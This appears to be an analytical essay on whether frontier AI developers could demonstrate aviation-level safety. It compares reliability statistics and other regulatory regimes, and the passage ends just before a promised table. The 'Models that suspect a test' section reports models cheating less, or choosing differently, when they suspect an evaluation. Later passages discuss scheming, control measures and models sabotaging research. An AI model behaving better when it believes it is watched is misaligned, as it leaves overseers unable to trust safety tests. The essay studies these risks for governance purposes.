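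For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds to a baseline. If the baseline lets each company assume that its rivals will release an equally dangerous model, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them may behave recklessly. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have different outside experts assess separate steps of a biological attack, so that none of them controls the final estimate.

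They answer the objection about unforeseeable uses by limiting what the thresholds cover. They think the case for holding the developer responsible is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held to account.

Russell goes further and puts the acceptable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In an interview in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he bases this on the chance of a nuclear meltdown that he takes as acceptable, one in ten million a year. Shortform (2025), summarising a podcast he recorded around the same time, gives the acceptable chance of extinction as less than one in 100 million a year.

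Russell adds that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio implies an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000. The company leaders cited in the same article put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A 10% risk over ten years would be about one million to ten million times his limit.

Russell's argument for a stricter limit on extinction than on meltdowns is reasonable, since extinction is worse. His specific limit is harder to defend. Extinction would kill vastly more than ten or a hundred times as many people as a meltdown, so the limit does not follow from expected deaths, and it does not come from an analysis of costs or benefits either. It is best understood as an illustration of how far current risk estimates are from what other industries accept. His 2026 request that governments themselves set acceptable risk levels for each type of consequence is more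 practical.

### Does aviation's one in a billion follow?

High stakes are a good reason to require evidence before an irreversible step, to have outsiders check that evidence, and to ask for more of it as the possible harm grows. They do not show that the right limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour, a figure that regulators derived from airliner accident rates in the 1960s.

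If the size of the loss alone determined the limit, aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would be far too lenient for an event that kills everyone. A failure that kills 200 people at that rate causes an average of 0.0000002 deaths an hour. An event that kills 8 billion people would have to have a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ an hour, 40 million times lower, to cause no more deaths on average. Nobody could demonstrate such a low rate for any machine.

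Measuring risk per hour does not transfer easily to AI either. An airliner's flight hours are easy to count, but an AI company may run a million copies of a model at once. If the company counts the whole service as one machine, a rate of one in a billion per hour allows roughly one catastrophe in 114,000 years. If it counts each copy separately, the same rate allows almost nine catastrophes a year. A workable limit on extinction risk would have to cover all the copies together, and probably all the companies too.

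## Could evidence about a frontier model reach that level?

A developer would have to show that its model met whatever limit a regulator set. The obvious method is to run the model for a long time and count the failures. In the early 1990s, researchers who studied aircraft and reactor software showed why counting cannot establish failure rates as low as one in a billion. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots.

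### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine has the same small probability p of failing in every hour it runs. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A tester who has seen n hours without a failure may have a good machine, or may have been lucky with a bad one. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p once a machine with that rate would get through the test only one time in twenty:

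e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one machine. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6 billion hours. If the machine fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours for 95% confidence. The table applies the rule to the FAA's four limits.

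| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 10,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made a similar calculation in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a standard ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely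 run more than ten, whereas AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

When a program fails a test, developers correct the error and continue testing, and statistical models can predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. At that rate of improvement, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the errors that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining errors very rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years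 of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what to expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, if the tester knew nothing about it beforehand. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Any confidence that it will last the million hours must come from something other than the test.

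Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. This could matter for AI, because a model in use would rarely face some of the decisions that worry people most, such as whether to copy itself out of its developer's network, while testers could stage thousands of them a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy.

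### What aviation relies on instead

Aircraft makers do not run a flight computer for three billion hours before selling it. The DO-178 standard sets no failure rate for software. Its stated reason, quoted in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, is that the available methods of estimating such rates were not trustworthy enough. The general safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, but it also says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

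Confidence in aircraft software comes instead from knowledge of the design, the process that produced it, and the service record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini examined these and found that even together they could not support a claim of one in a billion.

Knowledge of the design works best for physical structures. An engineer can make a bridge stronger than its heaviest expected load requires, and the extra strength protects against most of what they overlooked. Software has no comparable margin, because it may fail on one odd combination of inputs even if it handles much heavier use. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, but the proof relies on a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

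A good process supports only modest claims. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten met their target. An observer with no other information should expect the eleventh to succeed with probability (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far larger than one in a billion. Even the 92% is generous, because it depends on the eleventh product resembling the other ten.

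Service history is more persuasive, but it comes late. If all the airplanes of a successful type flew 1.5 billion hours without a particular failure, the rule of three would put the failure's rate below two in a billion per hour. That would not quite demonstrate the FAA's limit, and the record would not be complete until the fleet retired. Manufacturers make better use of service history by changing little between generations, so that the old airplane's record still applies to most of the new one.

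Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators demand a very low failure rate and then, since nobody can prove it, accept an insufficient method instead. Aviation's record since then has been better than that criticism might suggest. Levy and Perl know of no commercial crash caused by a failure in DO-178 software. But engineers wrote that software line by line, for narrow functions, and could examine what they had written.

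A frontier model has much less of this support. Its behaviour comes from training, and Levy and Perl note that it is spread across learned weights that are hard to inspect. Exact mathematical verification becomes impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and current models are far larger. The most important difference between a new model and its predecessor is that the new one can do things the old one could not. Years of harmless service from a model that could not design a pathogen provide little evidence about the safety of a successor that can.

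Good development practice is also weaker evidence for a frontier model. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful development is evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. It is reasonable to hope that a reactor shutdown system with very little code has no faults, but not that a language model has none, since it makes mistakes every day.

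### A billion conversations a day

Models are used far more than aircraft are. If a model held a billion conversations a day and went three days without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in a billion conversations, with 95% confidence.

At that rate, the model could still fail once a day. This would be an excellent record if each failure were a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist might catch, but an intolerable one if each could start an epidemic. For catastrophes, the relevant measure is how often the whole service causes one, and handling more conversations doesn't shorten the time needed to show that this rate is low. A developer needs three years without a catastrophe to show that its service causes fewer than one a year, and 300 years to show that it causes fewer than one a century. To show that it meets the British guideline for an accident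 that kills 50 people, 1 in 5,000 a year, it would need 15,000 years.

Even the modest claim about conversations assumes that somebody notices every failure. An air crash is hard to miss, but a conversation that helped someone grow a dangerous virus may look like a biology lesson, and investigators may never trace the harm back to it. If the developer detects only one in a hundred dangerous failures, the same three days without a detected failure show only that the rate is below one in ten million, which would allow up to 100 failures a day.

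The claim also assumes that the conversations are representative of the use that could cause the harm. Most of the three billion would concern things like homework, recipes and spreadsheets, and would provide very little evidence about how the model would respond to a trained microbiologist with bad intentions, or what it would do with control of a company's servers. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Attackers also differ from a random sample of users because they keep trying until something works. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

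Finally, conditions have to stay the same. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users learn new techniques. If someone posts a successful attack online, thousands of people may use it that afternoon, which would violate the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. Even a correction may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so a cautious tester would restart the count after every change.

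These assumptions are least realistic for rare catastrophes, which may involve hidden actions, unusual users and new circumstances. The evidence also arrives only after release, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers therefore have to look for the worst failures before release, in staged situations. The results are useful only if the model would act the same way in a real situation, and recent models often suspect that the situation is staged. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

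A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither is misbehaviour. But such suspicion weakens the evidence from a good result. Suppose testers stage a million opportunities for a model to do something dangerous, and it declines them all. The rule of three bounds the rate of dangerous behaviour at 3 in a million, provided suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If suspicion does affect it, only the runs without suspicion are evidence of what the model would do unobserved. If the model is suspicious in 96% of runs, 40,000 remain, and the bound is 3 in 40,000, which is 25 times weaker.

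Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

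A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

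OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

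Tests with gaps like these can still reveal serious problems, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap to judge how well test results carry over to real use. But such tests cannot support a claimed rate of one in a billion, because an unexplained difference of a few percentage points between tests and real use would be tens of millions of times larger than that rate.

### Extrapolating from near misses

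Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way to certify neural networks without waiting for failures. A public authority first sets a maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then tests whether its network meets that limit. This separates the value judgment from the measurement, and anyone who doubts a certificate can repeat the test.

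The measuring tool, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats the process for many inputs of the same type, averages the results and adds a margin of error. Both tools use near misses to estimate the failure rate, so the estimate may be wrong if the scores don't follow a normal distribution.

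RoMA has done well on small networks. For a 300-neuron system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. When researchers tested it on large language models by adding random typing errors to sentences, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, and failing that check removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still accurate. In one case, RoMA estimated the chance of a stable answer at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for ordinary purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

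The margin of error creates a further difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. For a margin t and 99% confidence, the number of samples needed is

n = ln 100 ÷ 2t²

If t is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and a developer testing a million samples a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system for cars, limited to one failure in a billion hours, but report no measured results for it. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that developers may have to abandon systems that are safe enough.

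Such a certificate would cover only the range of inputs the authority had chosen. It would not cover deliberate attacks or unforeseen events, and random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness inside the range. The scheme could be useful for a camera that must recognise pedestrians through a scratched lens, if the authority set a moderate limit. It has little bearing on whether a frontier model would help build a weapon, and Levy and Perl themselves list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

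### When the safety argument is wrong

As the earlier example of the 95% confident assessor illustrated, a tiny claimed risk means little if the argument for it may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening if it is. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is

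1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The total risk is therefore about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Even if further testing reduced the first term to zero, the total would barely change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. A standard Java search program contained an error for nine years before anyone found it. In safety engineering, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents as "so often wrong".

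The correction raises a risk estimate of one in a billion because almost any other figure is higher, although in principle it could lower an estimate. Safety arguments are still useful under the formula. If a second argument is independent of the first, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Independent safety arguments are difficult to construct for frontier AI. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations, any of which may fail. Astronomers estimating an asteroid's path can rely on a theory of gravity that has passed centuries of tests, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a model acquires in training. Two safety arguments about the same model may also share an assumption, such as that the model did not behave better because it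 suspected it was being tested. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would be a very optimistic estimate for such an argument.

### A limit of 0.25%

Developers may also be unable to demonstrate levels other than one in a billion. The 2025 proposal to limit a company's existential risk to 0.25% over its lifetime came with a forecast that companies would probably fail to show that they met the limit. If, within four years, companies built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, the author gave them less than a 20% chance of producing a high-assurance safety case, one thorough enough to show that the risk was below the limit.

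The limit is closer to aviation's than it looks. The annual figure calculated earlier, 1 in 4,000, is about 3 in 100 million per hour for the company as a whole, which lies between the FAA's limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, a company would need 12,000 years without a catastrophe to show that it meets the limit. The case must therefore rest on an understanding of the system, and the forecast identifies two main obstacles.

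One is theft, because the developer's safeguards would no longer matter if a hostile government stole the model's weights. A convincing case would need security that could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable intelligence services. The author doubted that any company could achieve this within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The other is scheming. The author gave about a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all provide favourable evidence, and thought that even then the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%, which is 12 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would need further evidence about 13 times as likely to appear if the system was safe as if it was not.

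That evidence might come from control measures, which aim to prevent serious harm even if a model is scheming. But the author saw a 40% chance that reducing risk tenfold with such measures would be impossible or too burdensome. Earlier AI systems could help with the research, adding perhaps six years' worth of work under optimistic assumptions. Five of those years would come from systems so capable that the developer would first need a safety case showing that they were not sabotaging the work.

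These figures are all one person's judgments, and the author expected them to depend heavily on how likely a reader initially thinks scheming is. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already below the limit, at least for this danger. Whatever the exact figures, a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it. Researchers might believe there is an 80% chance that scheming will never be a problem and still have no way of telling whether that is the case. The author considered a case for a 5% limit more achievable, though still difficult because of the security it would require.

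### Is the standard wrong, or should the system wait?

If nobody can show that a frontier model meets aviation's standard, the standard may be wrong. Aviation regulators themselves do not require statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion failure rate, because nobody could provide it. A test that every product fails also cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Officials who want the product anyway may accept paperwork in place of evidence, which is roughly what Littlewood and Strigini accused aviation of doing.

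The other conclusion is that deployment should wait. A developer's inability to show that a model is safe does not make the model safer. Aviation engineers already leave out any component they cannot show to be safe enough, or surround it with safeguards.

When a system cannot be shown to meet a standard, the right conclusion depends on where the standard came from. If regulators derived the limit from the amount of harm people would accept, the system may expose people to more than that, and regulators have good reason to delay it. If they borrowed the limit from another industry, the failure is weak evidence about whether the risk is acceptable. For AI, the limit of one in a billion per hour is borrowed, so a developer's failure to show that a model meets it is not enough to justify keeping the model off the market. The 0.25% limit is harder to dismiss, because it comes from weighing the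 danger from AI against the deaths and other losses that delay would allow. A developer that could not make a convincing case for meeting even a 5% limit would have little reason to blame the standard.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that people have three honest options: they can use a system with limited confidence that it meets its requirement, decline to use it, or openly set a less strict requirement, at least for its early years. They regarded the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and objected to overstating the technical evidence to avoid making that decision.

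Engineers can also reduce how much depends on the system. In 1991, draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism. Similarly, a hospital could have a pharmacist check every dose that a model recommends. Separate safeguards help much less if the danger is that the model will defeat them.

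The proposal that set the 0.25% limit did not conclude that every company should stop. Producing a high-assurance case would probably require a pause of many years, and a company that paused would lose its place at the frontier if its rivals carried on. A company notably more careful than the others could do more good by continuing, because it could use its powerful but unproven systems to reduce the danger from its rivals' systems.

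This is a serious argument, but almost any company could use it. The author expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way, and leaders tend to be optimistic about how responsibly they run their own company. The argument also doesn't show that the careful company's system is safe, since it only compares one danger with another. And it applies only to a company deciding whether to stop alone. If a government or an international agreement stopped all the leading developers together, the careful company wouldn't have any less careful rivals to restrain. The author thought this was unlikely in the time available.

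## Which regulated activities does frontier AI most resemble?

We can learn little about AI from a limit set for another industry unless AI resembles that industry in the ways that led regulators to choose the limit. People who argue about the aircraft standard are choosing a comparison class, the technologies or activities whose rules they take as the model for frontier AI. Most have considered only aircraft and operating systems, and each side can point to real similarities.

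It is more useful to ask why an activity has the rules it has, and then to check whether the same reasons apply to AI. Seven questions account for most of the differences between regimes:

- How many people could one failure kill, by a route that specialists take seriously?
- Could the survivors stop the harm and correct its cause?
- Did the people at risk agree to it, as a skydiver does?
- Can a single fault affect everyone at once?
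- Does the maker know what people will use the product for?
- Do intelligent opponents look for weaknesses and exploit them?
- Does a small trial show what will happen in full use?

An airliner can kill hundreds of people, but it does one job and few people try to sabotage it, so engineers can list most of the hazards in advance. Nobody could list all the uses of an operating system, and people could usually recover from its failures, so regulators concentrated on the dangerous uses. Medicines, spaceflight, pathogens, particle colliders and computer security combine potential harm, range of uses, risk of sabotage and ease of recovery in other ways, and authorities judge the evidence for each differently.

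### Medicines and Geoffrey Hinton's proposal

A drug company tests a medicine in stages and exposes more people only as the evidence improves. In the United States, phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 volunteers and are mainly used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials usually involve between 300 and 3,000.

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a medicine works. The FDA has traditionally asked for two well-controlled trials, although it may accept one with supporting evidence. By the usual statistical convention, a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a trial, so its chance of passing two is

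1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

Drug approval tests whether a drug works. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits rather than setting a fixed limit on harm, so it may approve a cancer drug that kills some patients and reject a headache pill that does the same. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes the task as proving that a medicine works in real patients, at the right dose, with risks understood well enough to justify its use.

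Drug trials before approval are often too small to detect rare side effects. For drugs that people take for long periods, international guidelines expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval. If none of them has a particular reaction, researchers can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 500 patients, using a statistical estimate called the rule of three. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. The manufacturer withdrew it 14 months later, after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. The main trials of the next two vaccines against the virus each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, because regulators now knew which rare harm to look for.

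Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants a similar system for AI. On a podcast released on 6 October 2026, he said that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He said that a drug maker has to convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) gives a similar figure for medicines, with a full set of clinical trials taking about a decade and costing more than $1 billion on average.

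According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton does not want AI development to stop, and he compares good regulation more to a car's steering wheel than to its brakes. He mainly wants to shift the burden of proof. Companies now release models and the public discovers the problems. Under his proposal, a company would first have to explain why its model was safe enough, and independent experts would check the explanation.

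Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, asks what it would take for an AI system to be approved. The FDA can set that standard for a drug because the application names a disease, a dose and a group of patients. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification, although a developer could write one for a particular use, such as advice on drug doses. Unlike a drug, a model may also change after approval and may be able to tell when it is being tested. A decade of trials would be useless for a model that its developer plans to replace within a year.

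Staged exposure is the part of the system that transfers best to frontier AI. A developer could give a new model to a hundred supervised users, then to ten thousand, and widen access as the evidence improved. This would work for harms that occur often enough to measure, but poorly for a rare catastrophe.

### Commercial spaceflight

US rules for commercial rockets treat people on board very differently from people on the ground. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch and the risk to any one member of the public is no more than 1 in a million. For people who work at neighbouring launch sites, the group limit is twice as high and the individual limit is ten times as high.

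A further rule covers disasters. An operator must be able to abort the flight, or show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened, or satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. The casualty limit does not depend on how unlikely the failure is.

The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended in 2014 that such limits keep the danger to a reasonable fraction of what other forms of transport impose on bystanders, take public outrage into account, and be low enough that nobody would expect a public casualty for many years. But a limit per launch does not cap the total risk. If companies made 200 launches a year, each exactly at the limit, they would cause one casualty every 50 years on average, and 2,000 launches a year would raise that to one every five years.

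The FAA sets no numerical limit on the risk to spaceflight passengers. According to its *Human Space Flight*, the agency does not certify any launch vehicle as safe for carrying people, and operators must tell passengers so in writing. They must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, give the vehicle's safety record and answer questions. Each passenger signs a consent form. Before carrying passengers, the operator must show that the vehicle works in a real test flight without them.

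Since 2004, Congress has barred the FAA from writing most safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights, to give the industry time to develop. The FAA may still ban a design feature that has killed or seriously injured someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) explains that this restriction, called a "learning period", was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028. The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new system. A committee it convened to collect the industry's views disagreed in 2025, saying that spaceflight "remains in an early development phase". Critics reply that companies have been slow to write voluntary standards despite the extensions.

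A person who asks a chatbot to pick shares is like the passenger, and a person who catches a virus that someone else built with a model's help is like the bystander. The spaceflight rules suggest warning the first person clearly and strictly limiting the risk to the second. They also show how a temporary exemption can last more than twenty years.

### Dangerous pathogens

Biologists work with pathogens at one of four biosafety levels, depending mainly on how easily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Harmless strains of *E. coli* need only level 1, with ordinary laboratory hygiene. Work with tuberculosis bacteria usually needs level 3, where air flows inwards from the corridor. Ebola needs level 4, where staff work in sealed suits or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets.

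Biosafety levels prescribe precautions but set no acceptable rate of pathogen escape. Some of the equipment must meet numerical standards. The air filters, for example, must catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Laboratories still have accidents. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

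These rules apply long before a product goes on sale, so they are relevant to a model that its developer has not yet released. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton said in the podcast that a stored model file does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when the company runs the model to test it. Testing a sufficiently capable model could endanger people who took no part in the test, as an experiment on a virus could, whereas a drug trial endangers its volunteers.

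A biologist usually knows what tuberculosis can do before opening the sample, whereas a developer learns what a new model can do only by running it. American biosafety guidance covers a similar problem with unfamiliar organisms. If one is closely related to an organism that needs level 4, laboratories handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the level. More than 400 scientists, including Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have asked for a comparable precaution, that models capable of hacking be offline by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*).

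### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up on Long Island in 2000, some people feared it might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could test this with a small trial, because a single strangelet of the wrong kind would be enough to destroy the planet.

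Physicists looked for evidence that nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays strike the Moon at enormous energies and have done so for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical observations to put the chance of a catastrophe below one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this was less reassuring than it sounded. With 6 billion people alive, the expected loss could be as high as

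6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120 lives

Nobody would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 people, but that figure was an upper bound. Physicists who reviewed the collider for its own laboratory relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not form.

CERN reviewed its Large Hadron Collider in the same way. In 2008 its reviewers estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes. But anything a cosmic ray created would fly straight through the planet, while the collider might create something slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast particles and have survived for very long periods.

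No regulator set a limit on the risk from particle colliders, and the laboratories chose their own safety reviewers. Even so, the reviews are a precedent for demanding a safety argument before an irreversible step when most specialists think the danger is imaginary. The demand was easy to meet, since it took a few physicists some months. They could point out that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 Large Hadron Collider programmes, without destroying the planet. AI developers would find the demand much harder to meet because they have no comparable natural evidence about frontier models.

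### Computer security

Security engineers look for weaknesses, fix those they find, and prepare for the attacks that succeed anyway. They rarely try to show that a system cannot fail. The card payment industry's rules are typical. A company that handles card data must scan its internet-facing systems every three months, hire or assign testers to attempt a break-in at least once a year, and install critical security updates within a month. It fails the scan if any flaw scores 4 or more on a standard ten-point severity scale.

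The best evidence for a security system is often that skilled people tried to break it and failed. The US government chose its main encryption standard, AES, after a public contest in which cryptographers spent years attacking the 15 candidates. AES is still widely used 25 years later. But SIKE, a candidate for a newer standard, also withstood years of scrutiny before two researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

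Some security standards set their levels by the type of attacker they must stop. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, credits a report by the research institute RAND with shaping many AI companies' policies on protecting model weights. The report's five security levels range from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable governments. The lower levels roughly match ordinary commercial practice.

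### Buck Shlegeris's objection

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them. He thinks people who want AI companies to write safety cases have borrowed from the wrong industries. Aircraft and reactors are hard to make safe because they have so many parts, but engineers understand each part, and none is trying to cause an accident. The AI risks that worry him come from an intelligent adversary, which may be a human user or the model itself. He argues that industries that face adversaries do not normally demand proof of safety, and that attempts to adapt safety cases to those industries are still experimental.

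He does not think computer security is a good model either. Security engineers mostly struggle with complexity too, while an AI system may consist of fairly simple software around one component that nobody understands. On this view, the closest comparison is with an organisation that suspects one of its own employees.

Some AI researchers who disagreed with Shlegeris replied that a model is an adversary only if its training went wrong, so a developer that cannot rule this out has not solved the problem yet. He accepted that a safety case might in theory avoid treating the model as an adversary. Others said that the case for requiring evidence never depended on copying aviation. They argued that companies are racing one another, and that having to show risks were below an acceptable level would give them a reason to invest in safety research. Shlegeris replied that researchers who make this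 argument should not present the requirement as standard practice.

There was less disagreement about how alarming the situation is. One critic called it horrifying that people might build transformative AI with far less confidence than they demand for a single airplane. Shlegeris agreed, and said his point was about which methods would help.

His claim about other industries is mostly right, with exceptions. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a defined group of attackers, and their regulator stages mock assaults at least every three years. Underwriters Laboratories gives a safe its TL-30 rating only if experts with power tools fail to open it in 30 minutes of work. Both tests provide affirmative evidence of security against an intelligent opponent, but only within limits the authority sets on how strong the attackers are and how long they have. A regulator could do the same for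 misuse of AI, for example by asking whether a team of trained biologists could get past a model's safeguards in a month.

Such a test is harder to set when the model itself is the opponent, because nobody can specify the abilities of a model more capable than any that exists, and the model might deliberately behave well during the test. The nuclear industry is also a useful comparison on responsibility. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that a nuclear plant's operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate.

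*Will Safety Cases have a strong, positive influence*, a review of expert opinion, finds that writing a safety case forces researchers to state their assumptions, but may also tempt them to argue backwards from the conclusion that the system is safe. People trying to break the system have the opposite incentive, which is one reason to include them in any assessment.

### Seven features, eight activities

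The table compares frontier AI with aircraft, operating systems and the five other regimes.

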